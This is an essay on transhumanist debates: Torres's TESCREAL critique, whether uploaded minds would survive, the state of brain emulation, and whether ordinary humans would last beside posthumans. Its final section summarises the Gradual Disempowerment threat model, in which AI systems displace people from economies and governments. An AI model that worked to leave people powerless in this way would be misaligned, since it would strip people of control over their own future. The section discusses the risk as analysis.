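The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the acronym is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree on nearly everything important, including elections and free speech.

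But people who share assumptions don't necessarily share a creed, and Brennan says that Torres often ignores the difference. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman, or may just buy malaria nets. The movement also acts on its strangest arguments less often than Torres implies. For example, philosophers in these circles debate whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify killing several people, but most regard this as a paradox to solve rather than as advice.

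Torres has defined "TESCREAList" in more than one way. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article first applies the word to someone who endorses most or all of the seven movements, and later to "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". On 5 October 2026, Torres used it for someone who accepts the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. A rationalist who gives to malaria charities is a TESCREAList by the second definition but perhaps not by either of the others. It would be unfair to label people TESCREALists by the loosest definition and then attribute to them beliefs that only the strictest one implies.

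Torres has a reply to Brennan's main example, the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres quotes a 2024 report by Yudkowsky's institute, which says it would be "tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. So at least one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence today would like it built eventually. This supports Torres's view that the two men disagree about timing and danger rather than the goal, but it doesn't show that everyone who worries about AI shares that goal.

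Other critics object to the thesis's politics. The sociologist James Hughes, a democratic socialist who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, responded to it in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh. They argued that the thesis treats a loose family of ideas as something like a right-wing conspiracy, and that the left has its own long tradition of hoping technology will transform humanity. In 1929, for example, the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal imagined human brains living on in mechanical bodies. Hughes and Sennesh think the left should compete to shape the future rather than leave it to libertarians.

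When R. U. Sirius, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*, raised the same point, Torres readily agreed that transhumanists vary. Many of the people Sirius had worked with were ordinary liberals, and around 2007 they talked much more about longer lives than about trillions of future people. Torres answered that Hughes had little influence compared with Bostrom, and that the acronym was meant to capture the worst aspects of these movements, which had become the most powerful.

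That is a reasonable defence of paying more attention to Bostrom than to Hughes, but it also considerably narrows Torres's political argument. If there can be a decent, democratic transhumanism, then the objection is to who is pursuing the project and what they mean to do with people who want no part in it, not to wanting to become posthuman.

### From becoming posthuman to replacing humans

Torres describes Silicon Valley's programme as having two steps: people first create posthumans or become posthuman themselves, and the posthumans then replace ordinary humans. The replacement view accepts both steps, while the coexistence view accepts only the first.

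In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it does so without leaving successors. These are close to the narrow and broad senses of human extinction. The people Torres criticizes dread final extinction, but either welcome terminal extinction or don't much mind it, provided that posthumans have arrived first.

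Torres uses the term "extinction neutralism" for indifference to whether humanity dies out. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for instance, has suggested that some "legacy humans" might persist into the posthuman era, and Toby Ord has written that fulfilling our potential would probably transform us into something beyond present humanity. Neither recommends extinction in these remarks. Torres believes that nearly everyone in these movements falls between neutralism and outright support for replacement, and that the difference hardly matters in practice because posthumans would have no reason to keep us.

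The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) disagrees with Torres in *The penalty of Adams*, arguing that most actual transhumanists don't consider the extinction of ordinary humanity necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He blames the confusion on bad biology, since bacteria survived the evolution of more complex cells and still flourish. Neither he nor Torres offers a survey, so neither has established what most transhumanists want.

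Even if Torres is right that humans would die out, "pro-extinctionist" is the wrong word for people who hope they won't. Someone who votes for a higher speed limit can know that more people will die on the roads without being in favour of their deaths. The proper charge against such a person is recklessness. That would be serious enough with the whole species at stake, and Torres could make it without claiming to know anyone's secret wishes.

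In October 2026 Torres objected to a different label, "AI successionism", which Häggström, Samuel and others had been writing about, and begged journalists to see that it was dangerously misleading. Most of the people Torres has in mind want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, and the term leaves them out. They hope to build an aligned superintelligence that will help them merge with machines or upload their minds, and they would be horrified if it pushed them aside. A reader who learned only about AI successionism might count these people among its opponents and conclude that they were on humanity's side.

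Torres is right that universal uploading would eliminate *Homo sapiens* even without any AI successionists. Torres also expects the two camps to quarrel more in public over which kind of posthuman should come next, and newspapers could easily misreport these quarrels as ones between humanity's enemies and its defenders. But Torres causes a similar confusion by applying "pro-extinctionism" to people who want humans to survive. It would be clearer to ask each person what they want to create, and what they want to happen to people who stay as they are.

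### What Thiel, Altman and Amodei have said

In a 2025 interview, Peter Thiel hesitated when Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should endure. His hesitation has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence that powerful people don't care whether humanity survives, but the context makes it less damning. Torres reports that Douthat had just observed that some people in AI hope to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine, and that Thiel said the question had many others implicit in it, then answered yes.

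Later in the interview, Thiel rejected uploading, saying "I'd rather have my body" and that he didn't want to be just a program that simulated him. He plainly supports becoming posthuman, in an immortal and much altered body, but he never says that unaltered people should disappear, and the interview offers almost no evidence that he thinks so. Torres acknowledges that Thiel doesn't seem to support replacing humanity with independent AIs.

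Torres says Sam Altman has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. In a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*, Altman guessed that humans would either serve as the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He thought a merger was probably the best case, but he used the word loosely. A merger could mean electrodes in the brain, he wrote, or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought the merger had already begun with phones and social media.

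Altman has also acted on such hopes. He was one of 25 people who signed up with Nectome, the brain-preservation start-up, and he put $180 million into a company that aims to extend human life. Although these actions show what he wants for himself, they don't show that he wants other people to disappear. In the blog post, fading away was the outcome he hoped to avoid.

Altman's argument still has a troubling implication. If people must merge with machines to survive, those who don't want to merge have no safe option, and Altman runs one of the companies creating the danger. This is much stronger support for Torres's complaint that a few people are deciding for everybody than for the charge that he wants human extinction.

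Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the weakest example of the three. In the sentences Torres quotes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei says that rapid medical progress might greatly lengthen lives, and perhaps allow people to increase human intelligence or radically modify human biology. He adds that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and that they carry risks.

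Torres takes this to mean that transcendence is the real goal and the risks are obstacles to it. But Amodei doesn't say that in the passage. Torres also admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, and infers the danger from what posthumans would do once they existed. Amodei's words show that he takes a posthuman future seriously and sees some appeal in it, but a person could write the same sentences while hoping that hardly anyone ever uploaded.

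Torres has clearer examples of people who want replacement, but they tend to have less power or their views are less well documented. Shiller openly recommends that we engineer our own extinction, but he is a philosopher, not the head of an AI company. Larry Page co-founded Google, but we know his views mostly through Musk and Tegmark. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many AI researchers who think it would be good to wipe people out, some of whom consider it unethical to have human babies, but he doesn't name them. Torres has shown that some powerful people want to become posthuman and that some people want humans replaced, but has given much less evidence that these are the same people.

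### The argument from consent

Torres's argument about power can succeed even if nobody wants humans to die out. A few companies are trying to build something that would permanently change life for everyone and might end it, and hardly any of the people affected have had a say. Torres suspects that most of them would strongly oppose posthumans taking over, and believes they should. The objection doesn't depend on this guess, because people who might have agreed can still resent not being asked.

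The argument doesn't apply equally to everything transhumanists do. A dying man who pays to have his brain preserved mostly risks his own future, and it isn't obvious why his neighbours should have a vote. But nobody can opt out of the consequences of launching a superintelligence. Uploading could also become something others can't opt out of, if so many people did it that the rest could no longer find work or keep their towns going.

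*Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Gebru and Torres and on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that these movements promise to liberate all humanity while relying on an idea of the human that leaves out Black and other marginalised people. If so, the people who speak for "humanity" have a narrow idea of who belongs to it, which is a problem even before any vote is held. Gebru and Torres also argue that the environmental harm from building AI falls most heavily on people who are already badly off and who are unlikely to be among the first to gain immortality.

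Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks the dreams of superintelligence and space colonies are mostly fantasy, and that billionaires use them to excuse the power they have now. He points out that even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be a better place to live than a Mars base of the kind Musk wants, because everyone on Mars would die without supplies from Earth. His remedies include tighter regulation and much higher taxes on the rich.

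Ćirković, who dislikes the book intensely, answers that a colony would depend on Earth only at first, as children depend on their parents. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible and then demanding laws to stop companies from building it. But the two positions are compatible, because a company can do harm while attempting the impossible. A company that tried to build a perpetual motion machine could still poison a river, and the government would have good reason to regulate it. Becker's argument about power would be stronger if superintelligence were possible, because the billionaires would then have far more power.

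A better objection is that stopping also means deciding for other people. Ćirković complains that humanists such as Kirsch want to keep humanity as it is without considering what future people might want. People who are dying now could make a similar complaint, as Bostrom has argued. But unlike launching a lethal superintelligence, waiting is a decision that society can reverse, at least for those still alive. Waiting still has drawbacks, but this difference means that the people who want to go ahead should have to make their case to the public first.

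Brennan applies the question of consent to Torres's own proposals. Torres has called for society to slow or halt technological innovation and, in another article, for an end to economic growth. For most of history, about half of all children died before they were 15; today 96% survive. Brennan asks what Torres's proposals would mean for premature babies and for disabled people who depend on new technology. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which Brennan doubts anyone could enforce without at least threatening military force.

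Brennan allows that Torres may have put these views more strongly than they hold them, and a moratorium on AI would be far less drastic than an end to innovation. But by itself, the argument from consent supports asking people what they want, not adopting either policy. They might vote for a moratorium, or they might decide, after hearing from both Torres and Bostrom, that they want the cure for ageing badly enough to take the risk.

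## Whether an uploaded person would survive

People who voted for a posthuman future could be mistaken about what they were choosing. In the universal uploading scenario, everyone enters the scanner freely and expects to wake up as software. If they are wrong, they all die there, and humanity goes extinct believing it has escaped death. The uploads would also believe they had survived, because they would seem to remember going into the scanner and coming out.

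Whether an uploaded person would survive depends on two questions that are easy to confuse: would the upload be conscious, and would it be the same person? García-Barranquero (2021), in *Transhumanist Immortality*, takes these questions from the philosopher David Chalmers. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | The upload is you | The upload is not you |
|---|---|---|
| It is conscious | You survive as software | You die, and someone with your memories takes your place |
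| It is not conscious | You continue in some sense, but never experience anything again | You die, and nobody takes your place |

On some views of personal identity, an upload could be you without being conscious. Suppose surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time, and the patient's conscious experience faded as they did so. Someone who thinks a person is a particular body might say that the same person was still there, but for the patient this would hardly be better than death.

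If the uploads were conscious but were not the people they replaced, everyone now alive would die, though the uploads would carry on human culture. This would be human extinction in the narrow sense but perhaps not in the broad one. If the uploads were not conscious, the same cities and conversations would continue without anyone experiencing them.

### The duplication argument

A program can run on two computers at once, and for Torres this is a strong reason to doubt that uploading could save anybody. Spelled out, the argument is:

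1. Suppose that an upload made from a scan of your brain would be you, because it would have your memories, character and way of thinking.
2. Technicians could start two uploads, A and B, from the same scan, and B would match you exactly as well as A.
3. So if A is you, B is you too.
4. But A could be in France while B is in China, and someone could delete A while B kept running.
5. One person can't be in both places, or be both alive and dead. A and B therefore can't both be you, and since they have equal claims, neither is.
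6. Whether A is you can't depend on whether somebody switched on a second computer. So A would not be you even if B had never existed.

Torres concludes that uploading a mind, even if it worked, would not be the same as uploading a self.

The argument is more vivid if the scanner does no damage and the original person survives. You get up from the chair and see your upload on a screen, greeting your family. You are still in the room, and if a technician were now about to shoot you, the upload's survival would be little comfort. Destructive uploading produces the same upload, and the only difference is that you die slightly earlier.

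The philosopher Susan Schneider, a former enthusiast for transhumanism, said of uploading in the festival debate that Edwards reports, "You'd kill yourself and produce a copy." She accepts that consciousness has a computational basis, so she can allow that the copy might be conscious. Patrick Hopkins, whom The New Atlantis describes as a transhumanist, also thinks uploading won't work.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

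Derek Parfit used another kind of duplication to reach a less gloomy conclusion. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and doctors and relatives say the patient survived. Parfit imagined transplanting each half of one brain into a new body, with both people waking up with the donor's memories and character. If only one transplant worked, we would say the donor was alive. If both worked, the donor couldn't be identical to two different people, but it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could make the outcome as bad as death.

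In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit concluded that "Relation R", rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R consists of the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link you to a later person, and it can hold between you and two people at once. Parfit thought that being destroyed and replaced by an exact replica would be about as good as ordinary survival.

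Someone who agrees can accept that neither upload is you and still think you have lost nothing worth keeping. On this view, uploading everyone would preserve what mattered in their survival if the uploads were conscious.

Parfit also described a case that makes his view hard to accept. A machine scans you and builds a healthy replica on Mars, but the scan damages your heart, and you have a few days to live. On Parfit's view this is nearly as good as surviving, because the replica will finish your book and love your children. Most people in that position would feel that they were about to die. Their feeling doesn't refute him, since our fear of death evolved in a world without replicas. But a transhumanist who uses Parfit's view to defend uploading must also accept that, if ordinary survival is only Relation R, our own deaths are less terrible than we thought and escaping them is less urgent.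 Parfit found this consoling, but it somewhat weakens the argument of Bostrom's fable about the dragon.

The neuroscientist Michael Cerullo argues that personal identity can branch. On his account, both uploads are genuine continuations of you. After the split they are two people with the same past, so one can die in France while the other lives in China without contradiction. This means that two different people can both have been you, which our ordinary idea of a person does not allow, though we may never have needed an idea that covered such cases.

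### Whether it helps to go slowly

Many people who would refuse to have their brain scanned and copied feel better about replacing its neurons one by one, because no one seems to die at any point. Wiley and Koene (2016), who advocate brain emulation, argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy* that this preference is a mistake. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the atom.

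Wiley and Koene connect gradual replacement and scan-and-copy through an imaginary third procedure. Tiny devices enter the brain, and each learns to imitate one neuron. Then someone flips a switch and all the devices take over at once. Scan-and-copy would build an identical brain somewhere else, so it differs from this instantaneous replacement mainly in distance. Wiley and Koene consider a range of distances between the old brain and the new one, and see no reasonable distinction between the two procedures. They also vary the speed of replacement, from an instant to many years, and argue that this makes no difference to survival either. If neither distance nor speed matters, then scan-and-copy and gradual replacement must have the same result.

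They also answer the objection that only scanning can produce duplicates. A surgeon could, in principle, adapt gradual replacement to leave the original brain intact, so the possibility of a duplicate can't count against scanning without also counting against gradual replacement.

An argument built from small steps can fail because the steps add up, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Someone could hold that survival depends on keeping most of the same working brain through each change, as a ship can survive having its planks gradually replaced but not being burned and rebuilt from drawings. The procedures do differ in this way, but it is hard to say why the difference should matter so much to the person undergoing them.

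A pause in the brain's activity can't be what makes scanning fatal, even though a popular explanation is that gradual replacement avoids such a pause. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality, and nobody thinks that these patients die and different people wake up.

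Even if Wiley and Koene are right, they have shown only that the patient survives both procedures or neither. Someone convinced by the duplication argument could conclude that gradual replacement also kills the patient, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

### Whether the upload would be conscious

Chalmers has used gradual replacement to argue that an artificial brain would be conscious. Because each artificial neuron does the old one's job, the patient's behaviour never changes. If the finished brain had no experience, then the patient's experience must have gone at some point:

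1. It might have vanished all at once, when a single neuron was replaced. It is hard to believe that one neuron could make such a difference.
2. It might have faded. Halfway through, the patient would see only a dull pink while sincerely reporting a bright red. The patient would be thinking clearly and paying attention, yet would be badly wrong about their own experience.
3. Both possibilities are implausible, so experience probably stays the same throughout.

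He also imagines a switch that moves part of a person's brain function back and forth between neurons and a silicon circuit. If the circuit produced a different experience, the person's experience of a tomato might change from red to blue and back with every flick. The person would never notice, because the switch leaves everything they think and say unchanged.

John Searle considered a similar operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and thought the implausible outcome was possible. The patient might be going blind and want to cry out, but hear their own voice calmly describing what was in front of them. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar 2011) compares the process to Alzheimer's disease in someone whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. People with Alzheimer's usually notice the loss when they fail at something they used to do. The patient with artificial neurons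 would still be able to do those things, so nothing would reveal that their mind was shrinking.

People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients who lose their sight after a stroke insist that they can still see. But their brain damage also disturbs their judgement, whereas Chalmers's patient reasons as well as ever. His argument makes it more likely that artificial neurons could support experience, but it doesn't rule out Searle's outcome.

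Searle's best-known argument is the Chinese Room. He imagines sitting in a room, receiving Chinese characters and following an English rule book to choose which characters to pass back. To people outside, his answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer doesn't understand either, because it too only manipulates symbols by rules. On this view, simulating a brain doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a volcano doesn't produce an eruption.

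The usual reply is that the whole room might understand Chinese even though Searle, who is only one part of it, doesn't, just as nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. But Searle's comparison with the volcano exposes a gap in the argument from gradual replacement. Replacing neurons one by one leaves a physical network of devices arranged like the old brain, while the usual upload is a program on a general-purpose computer. *Biostasis* (2024), a research review, notes that some people think first-person experience requires the same causal interactions between components as in a brain, which might call for specially built hardware. People who hold this view could accept Chalmers's conclusion about artificial neurons and still expect the program to feel nothing.

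Other critics think no hardware would be enough. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) ties consciousness to living bodies that maintain themselves against decay. Bekkers and Ciaunica compare the felt quality of an experience, such as the redness of red, to a wave, and the deeper process of undergoing life to the pool of water beneath it. In their view, newborns and people in dreamless sleep are undergoing life, but a machine that begs for its life is not, because it isn't keeping itself alive. They write about AI rather than uploads, but their argument would also apply to an upload, which has no metabolism.

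Bekkers and Ciaunica are right that the mind's independence from its material is an unproven philosophical hypothesis. But their own view rests on an equally contestable hypothesis, that experience is fundamental and the physical world is how experience appears to us. Gradual replacement of the brain also causes them some difficulty, because it is unclear whether they should count a patient with an artificial brain, whose living body still breathes and digests food, as alive in the relevant sense.

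Agar also worries that speed might destroy consciousness. An upload might think thousands of times faster than we do, and much of what the brain does quickly, such as keeping us upright, it does unconsciously. But those processes are quick compared with the rest of the same brain. If every part of a mind ran faster by the same factor, their relative speeds would not change, and engineers who were still worried could slow the machine down.

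### Aaronson on minds that can't be copied

Most of this debate assumes that a perfect copy is possible. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) asks whether physics allows one. He begins with the problems copying would cause. If you "faxed" yourself to Mars as information, someone would have to decide what to do with the original on Earth. If the original lived, you might expect a 50% chance of waking up on Mars, but it is unclear whether making a thousand copies there would improve your odds.

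He adapts a puzzle from Bostrom to show that these questions affect ordinary reasoning. An experimenter puts you to sleep and tosses a fair coin. After tails, you wake up in a white room. After heads, the experimenter makes a thousand copies of you and wakes one in a white room and 999 in blue rooms. You wake up and see white walls. If you started out thinking heads and tails equally likely, you should now be about 99.9% sure of tails, since only one in a thousand copies would see white after heads. Many people find it absurd to be so confident about a fair coin. But to end up at 50%, you would have had to start out thinking heads a thousand times more likely than tails, merely because heads creates more copies.

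Aaronson suggests that such puzzles could be avoided if minds were physically impossible to copy perfectly. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Measuring the state doesn't help, because measurement generally disturbs it. Aaronson doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, but tiny quantum events might be amplified enough to affect which neurons fire. If so, a scan could produce someone very like you who would eventually choose differently.

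If something about a person could not be copied, there could never be two perfect copies, and the duplication argument would fail. But this would not help the case for uploading to an ordinary computer. Any computer file can be copied, so the upload would lack whatever could not be.

A copy could lack the microscopic details of your brain and still preserve everything you care about, since those details change constantly and you survive that. Aaronson calls copyability an open empirical question and says he is sceptical of his own picture. He also warns against believing that minds can't be copied just because copies would be confusing.

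### Agar's wager

People may have to decide about uploading before anyone has answered these questions. Agar therefore treats the decision as a bet, which he calls "Searle's Wager" after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God. If computers can be conscious and the upload is you, uploading brings a longer life and a far more powerful mind. If Searle is right that computers cannot be conscious, uploading is suicide. If you refuse, you stay alive either way and can still have whatever improvements a biological brain can take.

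Agar argues that uploading would be irrational even if you were 80% confident of surviving. In the illustrative numbers below, a very long, healthy biological life is worth 100, an uploaded life is worth 120, and an ordinary remaining lifespan is worth 4.

| Choice | If uploads survive | If uploading is death | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 120 | 0 | 96 |
| Stay biological, with ageing cured | 100 | 100 | 100 |
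| Stay biological, with no cure | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Refusing is slightly better if medicine has already cured ageing. Otherwise, uploading is far better as long as your confidence in surviving it is above about 3%. Agar's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that radical life extension will arrive before uploading, which he expects because uploading requires a far more complete understanding of the brain. He accepts that uploading could be a rational gamble for someone with terminal cancer. A forum post on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* quotes the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who objects that refusing isn't safe if biological death is unavoidable.

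Even if ageing is cured, Agar's argument fails if the uploaded life is much better than the biological one. If a biological life is worth 100, someone 80% confident of surviving the upload should prefer uploading when the uploaded life is worth more than 125. Agar argues that we probably wouldn't value it that highly. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the smaller prize already buys most of what they want. Likewise, a healthy biological person with a few centuries ahead and a better memory would have little use for a mind the size of a planet.

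But the margin is small. By the formula for diminishing returns that Bostrom borrowed from health economics, an upload would have to live only about 35% longer than the biological person to reach 125, which software with backups might easily do. Agar's stronger point is that an uploaded life could be worse by our present standards. For example, parents want to keep caring about their children as well as be able to protect them, and a vastly altered mind might not care.

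In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that we can't follow a rule against doing anything that might entail death, because it would forbid too many actions, such as driving to work. This defeats the simplest version of the wager, in which any doubt about survival is enough reason not to upload. Agar's fuller version withstands the objection because it compares probabilities and rewards, and a 20% risk is far greater than the risk anyone takes by driving to work.

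People who no longer aged would also have a good reason to wait, since they could upload later but could never undo it. People who were dying could not wait, so if uploading came before treatments that stop aging, the sick and the old would probably be the first to upload. They would be acting reasonably even if they had serious doubts.

### What researchers can emulate so far

No one will face this choice soon. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal causes and effects, from a simulation, which only has to match its outputs. A language model trained on your diary might imitate your style very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation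 would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

Researchers have made the most progress with wiring diagrams, or connectomes. The brains they have mapped completely are tiny compared with the human brain, which has roughly 86 billion neurons according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times |
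| Fruit fly | More than 125,000 in the brain | The whole adult brain, in both sexes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked |

Software has detected 523 million connections in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which is about 0.2% of the mouse brain. In the human sample, researchers have fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at that price, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

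The usual microscopes also record little about the molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another, and nobody can yet reliably infer a brain's activity from its structure. Researchers hope to learn how by recording activity in a living brain and then mapping that brain. Such paired data are very rare, although Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announces a preliminary set for a zebrafish larva. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. In the roundworm, which has 302 neurons, the most recorded at once is about half.

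Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5% agreed that the brain holds long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. This is encouraging for people who hope to preserve their brains. But the neuroscientists reached no clear consensus on which physical features are critical, or at what level of detail, so a company that preserved brains today would be guessing about what to save.

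The expert forecasters in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole-brain emulation soon, and thought it would probably come in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all. They pointed to the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort that fell far short of its ambitions. They also thought AI could speed up the work, so estimates based on past progress could put emulation much too late.

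### The fly that walked

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems seemed to have overtaken these forecasts when it released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in a post quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). He also said that nobody knew what its experience was like.

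The sharpest rebuttal came from people who want emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model mostly switched them on and off. The glowing neurons in the video came from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which did not control the body. The demonstration also did not carry over a particular fly's memories, as an upload would have to. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* adds that neuroscientists wondered how the brain could control the body when there seemed to be no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

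Researchers at the University of Washington then made the same point with an experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body through trainable networks. The networks learned by trial and error to turn the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its brain can't have contained instructions for using them. One reviewer noted that the worm's rhythmic crawling signals may still have helped, and another wanted the researchers to try replacing the worm model with a random network. Even so, a virtual animal may move correctly with the wrong brain.

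### Why the upload's word would not be enough

Engineers could check whether an upload's neurons fired in the same patterns as the original's. A match would show that the copy was accurate, but not that it was conscious or that it was the same person as the original.

Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to convince us that they are conscious by making us laugh and cry, and by getting angry if we doubt them. Agar observes that Searle would predict the same behaviour. An accurate upload of you would have to insist that it was conscious, because you would, and it would either be sincere or behave as if it were.

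An upload's words would be better evidence of consciousness than a chatbot's, because a chatbot learns to talk about feelings from what people have written. If an emulation built only from a brain's wiring and chemistry began to wonder why it had experiences, the cause would probably be the same as it is in us. Searle could reply that the processes producing the words can occur without the experience, and no observation of the upload's behaviour would prove him wrong.

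An upload's testimony is almost no evidence that you survived the procedure. The upload would remember your childhood and say that the procedure had worked, but an upload made by a harmless scanner would say the same thing while you stood beside it. A destructive scan would also leave no original to dispute the claim.

A mistake about survival would therefore be very hard to discover. The first patients would choose uploading because they were dying, and their uploads would tell their families that it hadn't hurt. Each procedure would look like a success and make it easier for the next person to choose it.

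## Whether ordinary humans would survive beside posthumans

Some people would refuse to upload because they doubted they would survive it or because they liked their lives as they were. On the coexistence view, they could go on living beside the posthumans. Torres and other critics think this arrangement would not last.

### Torres's argument against coexistence

In October 2026 Torres gave the argument in a few lines, which come to this:

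1. Posthumans would run the world, since that is what the people who hope for them want.
2. Ordinary humans would then be useless in science, technology, the economy and politics.
3. Ordinary humans would also take up space and finite resources that posthumans could put to uses they thought better.
4. Rulers don't keep for long what is both useless and in their way.
5. Therefore ordinary humans would soon die out.

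Torres states the fourth premise as a question, asking why anyone would expect our species to last more than a moment. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres concludes that it would "almost certainly die out" even if superintelligence did exactly what its Silicon Valley makers wanted.

The first premise holds only for posthumans who think far better or faster than we do. Bostrom's definition also includes a woman who stayed healthy for 300 years, and she would have no particular power over her neighbours. For the posthumans with superior minds, the second and third premises are plausible, and most of the dispute concerns the fourth. People keep many things that take up room and have no practical use, such as pandas and ruined abbeys, because they care about them.

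### Rubin's road to extinction

Ordinary humans could also dwindle without anyone forcing them out. Charles Rubin's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) describes the future that Moravec and Kurzweil predicted, in which some people turn themselves into machines and the rest lose an evolutionary competition with machines. A few might survive "in zoo-like or reservation settings".

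Rubin denies that this is inevitable, but he explains why it would be hard to stop. Companies, armies and hospitals all have reasons to pay for the research, whatever they think of posthumans. We already accept artificial replacements for missing or defective body parts, and the replacements will improve. Rubin sees no obvious difference between fighting a disease with a manufactured drug and fighting it with microscopic machines. Because each invention relieves some suffering, and anyone who hesitates will hear that a rival will build it anyway, people could end the species one invention at a time without ever deciding to.

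Free choice alone probably wouldn't drive ordinary humans to extinction. If only one person in 1,000 refused every enhancement, 8 million ordinary humans would remain. If they raised their children to refuse too, and their numbers doubled every 25 years, there would be 8 billion after 250 years. The Amish, who restrict their use of technology, have grown at least that fast. For ordinary humans to die out, something would have to stop the refusers from raising families, such as the loss of their land or income.

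### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose both without anyone intending it. The paper is about AI, but the same mechanism would work with any population that could do human jobs better and more cheaply, including uploads.

They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers worth pleasing. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

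If machines did the work, most income would no longer go to workers. A government could tax the profits from the machines instead of its citizens' wages, and would lose little by neglecting the citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on revenue from a source such as oil and can be less responsive to its people. If the police were also automated, the government would no longer run the risk of officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

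Institutions may not reliably correct one another. If a government taxed the AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them, and the companies would spend part of their growing profits trying to change its policy. Any company or country that insisted on human control would also tend to fall behind those that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but have little say in what happens. Their example is the Indigenous cultures of North America, many of which produce remarkable art but remain marginal in the states around them. In "absolute" disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains that feed them.

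Only absolute disempowerment threatens the species, and the least certain part of the argument is that relative disempowerment would lead to it. A very rich civilisation might keep feeding people out of kindness or habit, but people would have no way to make it continue.

Uploading might not be a safe way to keep up, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who imagined an economy of uploads running too fast for biological people to compete. In his scenario, competition fills that economy with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals, so most people who uploaded to avoid becoming obsolete would become obsolete anyway.

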